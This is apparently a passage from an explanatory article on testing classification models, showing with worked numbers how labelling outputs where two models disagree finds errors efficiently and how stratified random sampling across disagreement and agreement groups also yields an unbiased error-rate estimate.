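A tester who wants to find as many errors as possible should first label the outputs on which the two models disagree. Suppose the models that disagreed on 40 of 1,000 inputs now process 10,000 and disagree on 400. The tested model is wrong on 200 of those 400, and on 300 of the 9,600 where the models agree. Labelling all 400 disagreements would find 200 errors, while labelling 400 outputs chosen at random would find about 20.

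But the error rate among the 400 disagreements is 50%, far above the true rate of 5%. Guerriero and colleagues warn that tests designed to find failures can't be used to estimate accuracy in operation, because their inputs may not represent normal use. A tester who labels only disagreements will also miss all 300 shared errors.

A tester can do both jobs by sampling at random within each group. Suppose people label 200 of the disagreements and find 100 errors, then label 320 of the agreements and find 10. The error rates are 50% and 3.125%. Weighting each by its group's share of all outputs gives

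0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 3.125% = 5%.

This finds 110 errors with 520 labels. Labeling 520 random inputs would find about 26, though it would estimate the error rate with almost the same precision. The 10 errors among the agreements are especially valuable because comparing the two models could not have revealed them.
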